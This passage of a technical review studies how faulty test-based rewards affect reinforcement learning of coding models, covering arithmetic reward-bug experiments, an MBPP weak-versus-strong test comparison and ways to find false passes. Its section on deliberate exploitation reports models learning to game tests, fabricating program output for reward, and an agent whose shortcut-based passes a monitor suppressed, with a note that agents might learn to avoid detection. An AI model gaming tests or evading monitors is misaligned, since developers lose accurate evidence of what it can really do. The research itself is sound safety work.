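Their theory also includes a result about tasks with several kinds of correct answer, which can be applied to Patch B because the reward treats any patch that always passes as correct. In the model, GRPO pushes up each kind of answer in proportion to its advantage and to how often the policy already writes it. Over unlimited training, the kind that was most common at the start replaces all the others. Rad and colleagues meant this as a warning that correct solutions lose variety. If the policy starts out writing Patch A 10% of the time and Patch B 20% of the time, both get the same advantage in any group, but Patch B gets about twice the total push. The model then predicts that the policy ends up writing only Patch B, with a perfect reward. If Patch A had been more common at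 the start, the policy would have ended up writing only Patch A. A real network shares what it learns between tasks, so training on other tasks could shift the outcome toward either patch.

### Systematic errors in arithmetic rewards

Egashira and colleagues studied how systematic errors affect a training run. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could always check the true answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a close relative of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four attempts per question and new questions at every step.

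They then added rules that made the answer checker wrong in a predictable way. Some rules caused false fails, such as one that rejected correct answers if the text contained the marker that opens a displayed equation. Others caused false passes. One accepted wrong answers within 10% of the true value, and another accepted any answer containing a chosen word, such as "Certainly" or "python". The table gives the share of single answers that were actually correct after training.

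| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, 20% of wrong answers pass | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, 50% of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, 50% of correct answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers with a displayed equation fail | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers within 10% pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
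| Answers with "Certainly" pass | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Answers with "python" pass | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false fails mostly delayed learning, though OLMo3-7B also finished well short when half of its correct answers were rejected. Both policies recovered even when the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first failed nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both could then learn arithmetic from the rewards again. Egashira and colleagues add that learning on a subject would stop if the policy had no way around the false fails, as when a checker rejects every answer in that subject. Some hidden tests come close to this. For example, an agent can't easily learn to guess the name `to_bool` from an issue that never mentions it.

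Systematic false passes did much more damage. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, the policy soon produced near misses reliably, and by about step 50 almost every wrong answer passed. Nearly all groups then had identical rewards, as in the group where Patch A and Patch B all pass, and learning levelled off, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

With "python" as the trigger, accuracy collapsed. The policy learned to write Python code and make up the output, since it could not run anything. Every such answer earned a reward, whereas actually working out the answer earned one only if the result was right. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policy opened with the word and still worked out the answer, so it kept much of its skill. The same pattern appeared in repeated runs, with two other training methods and with a 32-billion-parameter model, apart from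 a slight late decline in one near-miss run.

### The starting error rate is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues also tested a one-sided version of the rule that accepts near misses, in which the checker accepted them only above the true answer or only below it. This version accepts strictly fewer wrong answers at the start of training, yet the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. Accepting near misses on only one side probably pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate, since the true answer is no longer in the middle of the accepted range. The trigger "python" also caused a total collapse, even though its rate of false passes was very low at the start.

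They explain the different outcomes with a quantity called conditional advantage. If $S$ is the set of answers containing the trigger, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage answer $i$ would get from true labels, then

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

$C$ is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. To test the idea, one OLMo model was trained for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a reward for any answer that contained the phrase.

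The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's answers and had a $C$ of 0.27, because it tends to occur in worked calculations. When this phrase was rewarded, accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers but had a $C$ of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the policy to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar $C$, of −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The policy stopped using it before the false rewards could have much effect, and accuracy reached 89%. So false passes do the most harm when the policy already often produces the output that earns them, and the behaviour that comes with that output is worse than what the policy would otherwise do.

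By this reasoning, the same gap in a set of tests could affect different policies differently. Suppose again that 40% of narrow fixes are correct. Narrow fixes are then better than the average patch from a policy that gets only 20% right, so rewarding all of them would still teach it something, but they are worse than the average patch from a policy that gets 60% right. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that could already get close to the right answer. Accepting near misses mostly made this model collapse, while the other models had only reached a plateau. Rewarding the word "python" did not harm this model, because it never wrote the word.

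### How far the arithmetic results apply to code

A gap in the tests is more like these triggers than like random error, because Patch B passes every time. The policy can therefore shift towards wrong patches that pass, and as it does, more groups have identical rewards.

But the triggers in the arithmetic experiments were unusually easy to learn. One word earned a reward on every question, while the tests for each coding task have different gaps. Putting "19" in front of the year passes the year-parser test but wouldn't help in Pillow, where a patch could pass by returning the image unchanged. The policy could learn a trick that works across projects only if many gaps have something in common. Fixing just the reported case might be one. Regressions probably have less in common, since each one breaks a different feature.

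Egashira and colleagues' triggers did less damage when they were harder to use. In one set of runs, they rewarded any answer whose length fell within a certain range, because length is difficult for a language model to control. In most of these runs, the share of wrong answers that passed stayed below 30%, and the policy still learned, with a delay. The exceptions were wide ranges and ranges near 300 tokens, the length that answers tended towards anyway. They also made the word triggers work only some of the time. When "python" worked 80% of the time, it no longer caused a complete collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost normally.

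This last result doesn't establish that weak tests are safe as long as half of the tasks have better ones. In the experiment, chance decided separately for each answer whether the trigger worked. With real tests, a given kind of wrong patch passes every time on tasks whose tests miss it, but never on other tasks. If training returns to the same tasks several times, a policy could learn on which tasks that kind of patch passes. The arithmetic runs never repeated a question, so they don't measure how much this matters.

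Passing most tests also takes more than outputting a single word. Patch B has to read the input and return 1999 for "99", so it solves part of the task, like an answer within 10% of the true value. With ordinary weak tests, a plateau is therefore more plausible than the collapse caused by "python". A test like Pillow's, which never checks the output, gives less protection against collapse.

Egashira and colleagues left testing on code to future work. Gupta and Joshi's survey of studies up to September 2026 found no theory of exploitable false passes under GRPO and no training study of errors in judging agents' work. They treat errors that depend on the answer but that the policy can't learn to trigger as a separate group, and find that these errors gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. Their main example from code is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which found that false passes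 on MBPP clustered in particular exercises and describes the rewards they earned as "selection rather than learning".

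## Does training on weak tests teach a model to write more wrong code?

In the most direct experiment so far, small models trained on weak tests ended up about as good as those trained on much stronger tests. The share of wrong programs among those that passed did not grow during training. But the tasks were short Python exercises and the models barely improved with either set of tests, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work on real repositories.

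### The same training with two sets of tests

Rajan had suggested training on tasks with weak tests and on the same tasks with repaired tests, then comparing the results. Chuyifei Zhang carried out a version of this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using exercises from MBPP. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. The runs were otherwise identical, using GRPO with eight attempts per group, 250 training tasks, 400 steps and five random seeds. Zhang used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct as the main model and repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama-3.2 1B.

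Zhang recorded the main questions and the rules for answering them before seeing the results. This preregistration prevents a researcher from picking whichever analysis looks best afterwards. Under the main rule, weak tests would count as harmless on average if the data could rule out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more on new tasks. Zhang used the extra tests to score every model on 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, another set of short exercises with added tests.

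The Qwen model trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, well below the limit, and six ways of calculating the bound gave values between 0.70 and 1.07. The two other model families also met the rule when both benchmarks were combined, though Llama's MBPP results alone could not rule out a loss above 1.5 points.

A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the average gain from training. Both versions of the Qwen model gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and about 1.6 on HumanEval+, or roughly 2 points overall. The experiment therefore rules out a large drop in ability, but weak tests could still have made the gain from training considerably smaller.

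### What the extra reward paid for

The Qwen model trained on the original tests had a training reward 8.37 points higher than the one trained on the extra tests. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 8.82% of the first model's attempts, enough to account for the difference, and about 15% of its rewarded programs. These programs are only apparent false passes, because the extra tests can be wrong too.

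Zhang could predict which tasks would produce apparent false passes. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Ranking the tasks by this share gave nearly the same order as ranking them by apparent false passes during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 training tasks that this check had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were apparent false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

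Zhang audited all 2,821 apparent false passes from the Qwen runs and confirmed 47.57% of them as wrong code. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. In one exercise, for example, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution used to generate the expected answers has a bug and returns 0 for "Aaa", so a correct program that returns 1 fails. Other programs were correct but too slow, or crashed on inputs the task did not allow.

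The estimate began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more of these faults, so it could fall further. One person also made all the final rulings. Zhang labels the figure exploratory, meaning it came from analysis done after seeing the data.

| Finding | Status | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the early audit and apparent false passes in training | Preregistered | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
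| Extra share of apparent false passes on flagged tasks | Preregistered | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Change in their share over 400 steps | Preregistered | None detected | Slight fall | None detected |
| Apparent false passes confirmed wrong | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Effect of weak-test training on new tasks that also have weak tests | Exploratory | 1.6-point loss | 1.4-point gain | Loss, but too uncertain to count |

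Only the last row suggests damage to the model's ability, and the results there go in opposite directions for two model families. Even for Qwen, five of the 47 tasks account for 60% of the gap.

If about 15% of rewarded programs were apparent false passes and nearly half of those were wrong, then only about 7% of the rewards in the Qwen runs went to confirmed wrong code. In SWE-Gym, at least about a quarter of the distinct passing patches were wrong. The Qwen experiment therefore tested a fairly low rate of rewards for wrong code. It also compared weak tests with other imperfect tests, since correct code sometimes failed the extra tests and earned no reward.

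### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them to exploit the tests. A calculation in Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, shows what pure selection would look like. Suppose that training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and that $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives an answer $y$ to a task $x$ with probability

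$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Every passing answer becomes more likely by the same factor, whether it is correct or not.

In the year-parser task, suppose the original model writes the correct Patch A 10% of the time, the incomplete Patch B 5% of the time, and a patch that crashes the other 85%. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 20, the three weights become 2, 1 and 0.85. Dividing by their sum gives 52% for Patch A, 26% for Patch B and 22% for crashes. Patch B makes up a third of the passing patches both before and after training.

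But the policy now writes Patch B five times as often. It writes less wrong code overall because it writes fewer patches that crash, but it writes more wrong code that passes the tests. With a test on "05", training would have made Patch B rarer. So even if training only selects, with weak tests it multiplies mistakes that better tests would have removed. Weak tests can therefore do harm even when the share of false passes stays flat, because a flat share shows only that the policy isn't shifting from correct answers towards wrong ones.

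In the MBPP experiment, apparent false passes made up 14.5% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Training had plenty of opportunity to increase this share. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was an apparent false pass, so these programs received all of the positive advantage. The same happens when two rollouts produce Patch B and the other six crash.

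Zhang also looked at 11 tasks where the same wrong output recurred during training, and generated new programs for them with the untrained models. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, that wrong output was at least as common before training as after it for nine of the 11 tasks. (Other ways of combining the three families give seven or ten.) This is the best evidence for selection, since training can't have taught a model something it was already doing. However, it covers only the most persistent errors and would miss a new kind of mistake that appeared on a few tasks late in training.

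Third, on the task with the largest persistent source of false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had evidently not settled on a single program that passed the tests. This evidence is weaker because the 55 programs could still share one bad approach.

### Twice as many steps

Because 400 steps may be too few for a model to learn to exploit weak tests, Zhang preregistered new runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds for each set of tests. Zhang measured the share of groups in which every passing program was an apparent false pass. This share would count as growing only if it rose measurably over the run and was higher in the second half than in the first, and if a second measure agreed. None of these conditions held. In both families, the average trend was almost exactly zero, while the share of attempts that produced a genuinely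 passing program kept rising.

The evidence is much better for DeepSeek than for Llama. A rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.5 points over the whole run, would probably have shown up in the DeepSeek runs. In the Llama runs, a rise of about four points would have been missed 63% of the time. Zhang did not extend the Qwen runs. The longer runs reused the same 250 tasks.

By one estimate, the Llama model produced apparent false passes slightly more often as training went on, by about 0.16 points per 100 steps, even though they did not grow as a share of passing programs. The same happens in the year-parser calculation, where Patch B becomes more common along with Patch A. By a second estimate, the Llama model's increase was not distinguishable from zero.

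### When the share might grow

Ordinary training doesn't follow the selection formula exactly, and Zhang's runs had no penalty for drift. Li and colleagues studied what can change the share of wrong answers. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8, and rewarded the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same rewarded wrong answer. Every problem still had exactly one, so by the usual measure the checker was equally bad in every run.

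Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong, because the researchers had deliberately included some of the wrong answers in its earlier training. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, reinforcement learning cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between seeds. With GRPO in groups of eight, the share fell by 10 points when the wrong answers differed and rose by 66 points when they were the same.

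Li and colleagues attribute this to the model using the same parameters for every problem. When a wrong answer is rejected on one problem, training lowers its probability on that problem and on the others. Training on the other 63 problems therefore lowers the probability of a wrong answer that is accepted on only one, while nothing lowers the probability of a wrong answer that is accepted on all of them. The difference disappeared when they gave each problem its own copy of the network. With large training steps, however, even wrong answers accepted on only one problem became more common.

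They suggest, but haven't tested, that the share stayed flat on MBPP because each task's tests have their own gaps. This explanation fits only partly, because wrong answers accepted on a single problem usually declined in their network, while the MBPP share stayed flat in two of the three families.

By the same reasoning, the result for repository agents would depend on how many tasks there are in which a mistake is rewarded. If most tasks had a test that caught fixes for only the reported case, training could discourage such fixes even on tasks without one. If few did, such fixes could spread. In the multiplication experiment, however, a shared mistake always involves the same two digits, whereas two narrow fixes in different projects share an approach but perhaps no code. It isn't known whether rewarding one such fix makes the other more likely.

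Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general condition. Let $q$ be the share of passing answers that are wrong. Let $s_{\text{correct}}$, $s_{\text{false}}$ and $s_{\text{fail}}$ be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, false passes and failing answers more likely. If the tests never reject a correct answer and the updates are very small and free of sampling noise, $q$ grows whenever

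$$(s_{\text{false}} - s_{\text{correct}}) \cdot (s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{fail}}) + q\,\lVert s_{\text{false}} - s_{\text{correct}} \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that turn failing answers into correct ones favour false passes even more. In the year-parser task, a policy that is still learning to accept two-digit years might learn Patch B's simple rule more easily than the full one. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so false passes can reinforce themselves once they are common. All three directions depend on the current policy. Even if a small model's false passes hold steady for 400 or 800 steps, they may still grow in a stronger model or on a dataset where $q$ starts higher.

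Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the record of a training run whether the passing answers were right, because the rewards would be the same either way. Zhang could follow the share on MBPP only because a second set of tests existed.

### From short exercises to repositories

Training had little effect on the models, which is perhaps the biggest obstacle to applying the MBPP result to coding agents. The models improved by only about 2 points, so they had little chance to learn to write more wrong code. They had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model trained for longer could improve or worsen much more.

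The tasks also leave out most of what an agent does. An MBPP program is a short function that the model writes in one go, whereas an agent decides which files to read, what to test and when to stop. Without those decisions, the tasks can't show whether rewarding Patch B also teaches an agent to stop after one check. Half of the clearly wrong patches that Wang and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified were regressions, which hardly arise when there is no existing code to break.

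The SWE-Gym audit provides a little evidence from real repositories. False passes were about as common in patches written during reinforcement learning (29%) as in the main sample (26%). This is compatible with selection, but the audit compared two separate samples instead of following one policy through training.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), however, mentions in passing an anonymous study in which making half of the training checks too permissive reduced a model's true capability by 7 points. The paper doesn't specify the model or the tasks, so the result is hard to compare with Zhang's. The wider literature doesn't settle the question either, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

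### Deliberate exploitation

The false passes on MBPP looked like honest attempts, and Zhang searched for signs of deliberate cheating and found none. But training can make deliberate exploitation more common. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned six models on example runs, 1.2% of which contained deliberate exploitation, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six began exploiting the tests, and their real performance collapsed.

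The Qwen Team saw the same kind of growth in a coding agent. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without a monitor that reviewed the record of each rollout and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. The team updated the monitor during training as the model found new shortcuts. Without the monitor, a growing share of the model's successes depended on shortcuts, and its legitimate performance dropped sharply late in training.

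| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, without suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The agent trained with the monitor passed the tests less often overall, so a developer who compared only the pass rates would have chosen the agent that cheated.

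The 20-point rise in legitimate successes probably overstates how much better the agent became at programming. Some of the unmonitored agent's suspicious runs may have ended in correct patches, or the agent might have solved those tasks honestly if it had needed to. The same monitor was used for both the penalties and the final measurements, so an agent that had learned to avoid detection would also look legitimate. A legitimate success is only a patch that passed without triggering the monitor, so Patch B would count as one.

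Exploitation may grow even though ordinary false passes did not, because one shortcut can work on many tasks. Such a shortcut is like the wrong answer that was accepted for all 64 multiplication problems, or the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

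## How can false passes be found and corrected?

Finding an honest mistake like Patch B's, which turns "05" into 1905, requires running the patch on an input like "05" or noticing the error in the code. Developers can write stronger tests, compare a patch's output with the gold patch's, or have a model judge whether the tests fit the task. They can also adjust rewards to account for the tests' average error rates, but this doesn't identify which patches are wrong. New tests need checking too, because many model-written tests reject the correct fix or still pass the wrong patch.

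### Writing stronger tests

*SWE-ABS* strengthens the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages, using GPT-5 for both. In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests, including some for unusual inputs. It then reviews the new tests and rewrites any that depend on details specific to the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. The researchers keep only the tests that the gold patch passes.

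The next step is to find relevant code that no test has run. Program slicing starts from the lines that the gold patch changed and follows variables and conditions to find the lines that affect the change and the lines that the change affects. The search stays within the same function or class, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project. A coverage tool records which of these lines the tests run, and GPT-5 writes tests for the rest.

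Whether this step leads to a test that catches Patch B depends on how the gold patch is written. If the gold patch handles the 1900s and the 2000s on separate lines, the test on "99" never runs the line for the 2000s, and the model would have to write a test for a year like "05" to cover it. If the gold patch handles both in a single expression, "99" runs the whole line and the coverage tool reports no gap.

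The second stage deals with such cases by creating wrong patches on purpose. GPT-5 writes up to two patches per task, called mutants, that pass the original tests but get something wrong. Three model votes then decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the gold patch. If a wrong mutant passes all the tests written so far, the model writes a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails. If a mutant behaves correctly but fails a test, the model loosens that test.

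One mutant comes from the astronomy library Astropy. The issue requires a file reader to ignore letter case, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. The gold patch converts each value to upper case before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", and it passes because the tests use only those two spellings. It would fail a test that used "No".

A model asked to write a wrong patch sometimes writes a correct one. In a Matplotlib task, GPT-5 explained how its mutant broke the grid settings, but the code was the same as the gold patch apart from a missing comment. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches that would pass the tests, without showing it the gold patch, and 28 of the 91 that passed matched the gold patch. A test written to reject such a patch would reject a correct solution. SWE-ABS compared the models' votes with human labels on 100 mutants, and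 they agreed on 98.

The strengthened tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The patches came from 30 leading agents, and at least one failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's added tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

Most of the improvement came from asking for more tests. The tests from the first step alone caught patches on 190 tasks, the coverage step raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. The procedure cost about $2.50 per task, so running it on all 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym would cost roughly $6,000, plus the time of whoever checks the results. The researchers suggest using strengthened tests for training but haven't tried it.

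### Running the old code, the gold patch and the suspect patch

Developers can also start from a patch they suspect is wrong and look for an input that exposes it. They run the old code, the gold patch and the suspect patch on the same inputs and compare the results. The results below for Patch B assume that the gold patch also happens to ignore spaces around the year, which the issue never mentions.

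| Input | Old code | Gold patch | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1987" | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 |
| "99" | error | 1999 | 1999 |
| "05" | error | 2005 | 1905 |
| "99 " (with a space at the end) | error | 1999 | error |

The result for "05" shows that Patch B is wrong, but it would not count under the rule Zhang and colleagues used in SWE-Gym, because that rule requires the old code and the gold patch to agree. This requirement makes regressions easy to judge. If the developers' fix did not change a behaviour, other patches should normally not change it either, so the auditors don't need to work out what the issue asked for.

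When a fix is incomplete, the old code and the gold patch should give different results, because the issue requires a change. The gold patch's result is acceptable, but others may be too, so someone has to check whether the issue requires that result. The issue requires it for "05" by specifying that 00 to 68 mean 2000 to 2068. No such requirement covers "99 ", so a difference there is not evidence against Patch B.

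Rajan's probes can find incomplete fixes because they compare only the gold patch and the suspect patch. Each probe tries six to twelve inputs. Rajan runs it twice on the gold patch and drops any input whose result changes, since random output could otherwise look like a mistake. If a probe included "05", Patch B would go to a reviewer, who would decide whether 1905 was an acceptable answer.

The comparison can only reveal differences on the inputs it tests. A script that tried only "70", "85" and "99" would find no difference between Patch B and the gold patch. A difference can prove a patch wrong if the issue specifies the correct behavior for that input, but a patch that matches the gold patch on a dozen inputs may still be wrong.

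Developers can turn an input that exposes a wrong patch into a hidden test. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it passed with the gold patch and with every passing patch that they had not counted as a false pass. This left 493 new tests on 143 tasks, which caught about a quarter of the false passes. The second condition protects correct patches that work differently from the gold patch, but it also protects wrong patches that the audit left unresolved. If a patch like Patch B were among those, a test on "05" would be discarded.

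A test written for one wrong patch can catch the same mistake in others. Rajan wrote tests for 12 wrong patches on eight tasks in the DeepSWE 1.1 benchmark, then ran the tests on all 437 passing patches for those tasks. The tests rejected 31 patches, including the original 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so some of them may be correct patches that the new tests wrongly reject.

### Asking a model to judge the task

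In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a judge that assesses the task instead of individual patches. The judge is an agent that receives the task's instructions, code and tests, and sometimes the gold patch. It can read files and run commands before deciding whether the instructions are clear enough and whether the tests match them. The judge runs several times, and a vote across the runs settles each question.

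The team compared the judge's answers with human labels. The judge did well at deciding whether the instructions were clear, with a precision of at least 95% in every setting. It did less well at deciding whether the tests matched the instructions. The best setting overall used three votes from Qwen-Max, worked examples and the gold patch, and reached a precision of 75.93% and a recall of 87.23%. If "the tests match" is the positive answer, as the measure's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks the judge approved had tests that did not match, and the judge rejected about 13% of the tasks whose tests did match.

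These percentages seem to come from a small set of tasks. They fit a benchmark in which 47 tasks had matching tests and the judge approved 41 of those and 13 others. Without the gold patch, precision and recall were both 78.72%, which would mean the judge approved 37 of the 47 and 10 others. The gold patch therefore led the judge to approve more tasks, but by these counts the difference is only seven.

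The judge could easily approve the year-parser task, because the task's one test checks something the issue asks for. To reject the task, the judge would have to notice that no test covers the years 2000 to 2068. The Qwen Team similarly says that the judge has to work out from the code what behaviour the tests cover. The team's measure combines several kinds of mismatch, including tests that check something unrelated to the instructions, so it doesn't show how often the judge notices a missing test.

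Developers who use the judge as a filter drop every task it rejects. Dropping the year parser task would stop training from rewarding Patch B, but it would also discard the test's correct results for Patch A and the patches that crash.

### Adjusting the rewards for the error rates

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues leave the tests unchanged and instead correct the reward for the tests' average error rates.

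Let $r$ be the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $r^*$ be the result that perfect tests would give. Let $\rho_0$ be the false-pass rate, called $f$ in earlier sections, and $\rho_1$ the false-fail rate, which is $1 - t$. A wrong patch then earns $\rho_0$ on average and a correct one earns $1 - \rho_1$. A single equation covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\, r^*$$

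Subtracting $\rho_0$ and dividing by $1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$ gives a corrected reward whose average equals the true one:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

The divisor is Youden's index $J$, which must be positive. With $\rho_0 = 0.25$ and $\rho_1 = 0.05$, $J$ is 0.70, so a pass scores 1.07 and a fail scores −0.36. The average score is then exactly 1 for correct patches, which pass 95% of the time, and 0 for wrong patches, which pass 25% of the time.

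Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. It needs both error rates, and when $J$ is small the corrected rewards become large and erratic. Their forward correction needs only the false-fail rate. It multiplies each rollout's update by $\rho_1$ if the tests pass and by $\rho_1 - 1$ if they fail. The average weight for correct patches is

$$(1-\rho_1)\,\rho_1 + \rho_1(\rho_1 - 1) = 0$$

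and for wrong patches it is

$$\rho_0\,\rho_1 + (1-\rho_0)(\rho_1 - 1) = -(1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)$$

On average, then, training lowers the probability of wrong patches and does not directly change that of correct ones. Correct patches still become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

GRPO's usual normalisation cancels the backward correction. The corrected reward has the form $a r + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the same for every rollout and $a$ is positive. The group's mean becomes $a\bar{r} + b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a$ times the old one, so

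$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar{r} + b)}{a\,\operatorname{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

which is the original advantage. If four of eight rollouts pass, for example, the corrected rewards are 1.07 and −0.36. Their mean is 0.36 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are still 1 and −1. The forward weights also have this form, and the same normalisation would cancel them too.

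Cai and colleagues point this out and avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly, without subtracting the group's average.

However, correcting with constant error rates mainly changes the size of the updates. When the backward correction subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, $\rho_0$ cancels out of the numerator, leaving the uncorrected difference divided by $J$. In the example, this makes every update about 1.43 times as large. The reward then has more influence relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, but training still favours the same patches. If errors are random, the uncorrected updates already point in the right direction on average.

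The corrections helped in experiments on maths problems. In one, the answer checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six maths benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrected runs also omitted GRPO's usual normalisation, which may explain some of the gain.

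This experiment provides little evidence about weak tests, because every wrong answer had the same chance of passing. The checker gave identical answers the same verdict, as real tests normally would. But similar wrong answers could get different verdicts, so the policy could not learn a kind of mistake that reliably passed.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues estimated the false-fail rate during training by having a small model recheck a sample of rejected answers. They did not recheck accepted answers because they assumed that false passes were negligible. With weak tests, developers would instead need to estimate the false-pass rate, $\rho_0$, which requires finding wrong patches that pass. Once they have found such patches, they can correct the labels directly.

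### Why an error rate can't single out Patch B

Suppose again that a group contains two of Patch A, two of Patch B and four patches that crash. Two of the six wrong patches pass, so the false-pass rate in this group is exactly one third, and the false-fail rate is zero. The formula then gives these rewards:

| Patch | Test result | Corrected reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
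| Patch B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crash | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The rewards for the six wrong patches average zero, as they should, but only because the formula penalises the crashes. Patch B still gets the same reward as Patch A, as it would under any formula that uses only the test result. Using a single rate for the whole dataset is even less accurate, because it also applies to tasks whose tests have no gap.

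Putting patches like Patch B in their own category doesn't help either. They always pass, so their false-pass rate is 1 and the correction would divide by zero.

Estimating a separate rate for each task could make things worse. If a task's tests pass 95% of correct patches and 90% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.05 and the backward correction makes every update 20 times as large. This would recover a weak signal if the errors were random, but if they are systematic, it gives the most weight to the tasks with the worst tests and amplifies their rewards for wrong patches.

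Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on the content of an answer. In that case, they recommend making the checker more reliable or modelling how its errors vary between answers.

### Do the repairs work?

A new test should pass on the gold patch (the developers' own fix) and fail on the wrong patch it targets. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, eight of which had a confirmed wrong patch that passed. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some of these imported code from the wrong place, and one checked for the opposite of the function's documented behavior. If the 65 failing tests were used as hidden tests, they would reject the gold patch and probably every other correct patch.

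Rajan removed the tests that failed on the gold patch and asked a model judge whether each remaining test would reject its target. In most runs, the judge voted three times on each test. Of the 42 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 16 were wrong. In all 16 cases, the test passed on both the gold patch and the target, so adding it would not have changed the result.

The judge did worse in a run without the check on the gold patch. It marked seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one had been. No version of the procedure repaired more than two tasks. The later versions were also at a disadvantage because a file had changed, and 19 of the 20 wrong patches that the tests targeted were no longer the ones Rajan had confirmed. The program raised no error, and Rajan found the mix-up only by running the tests.

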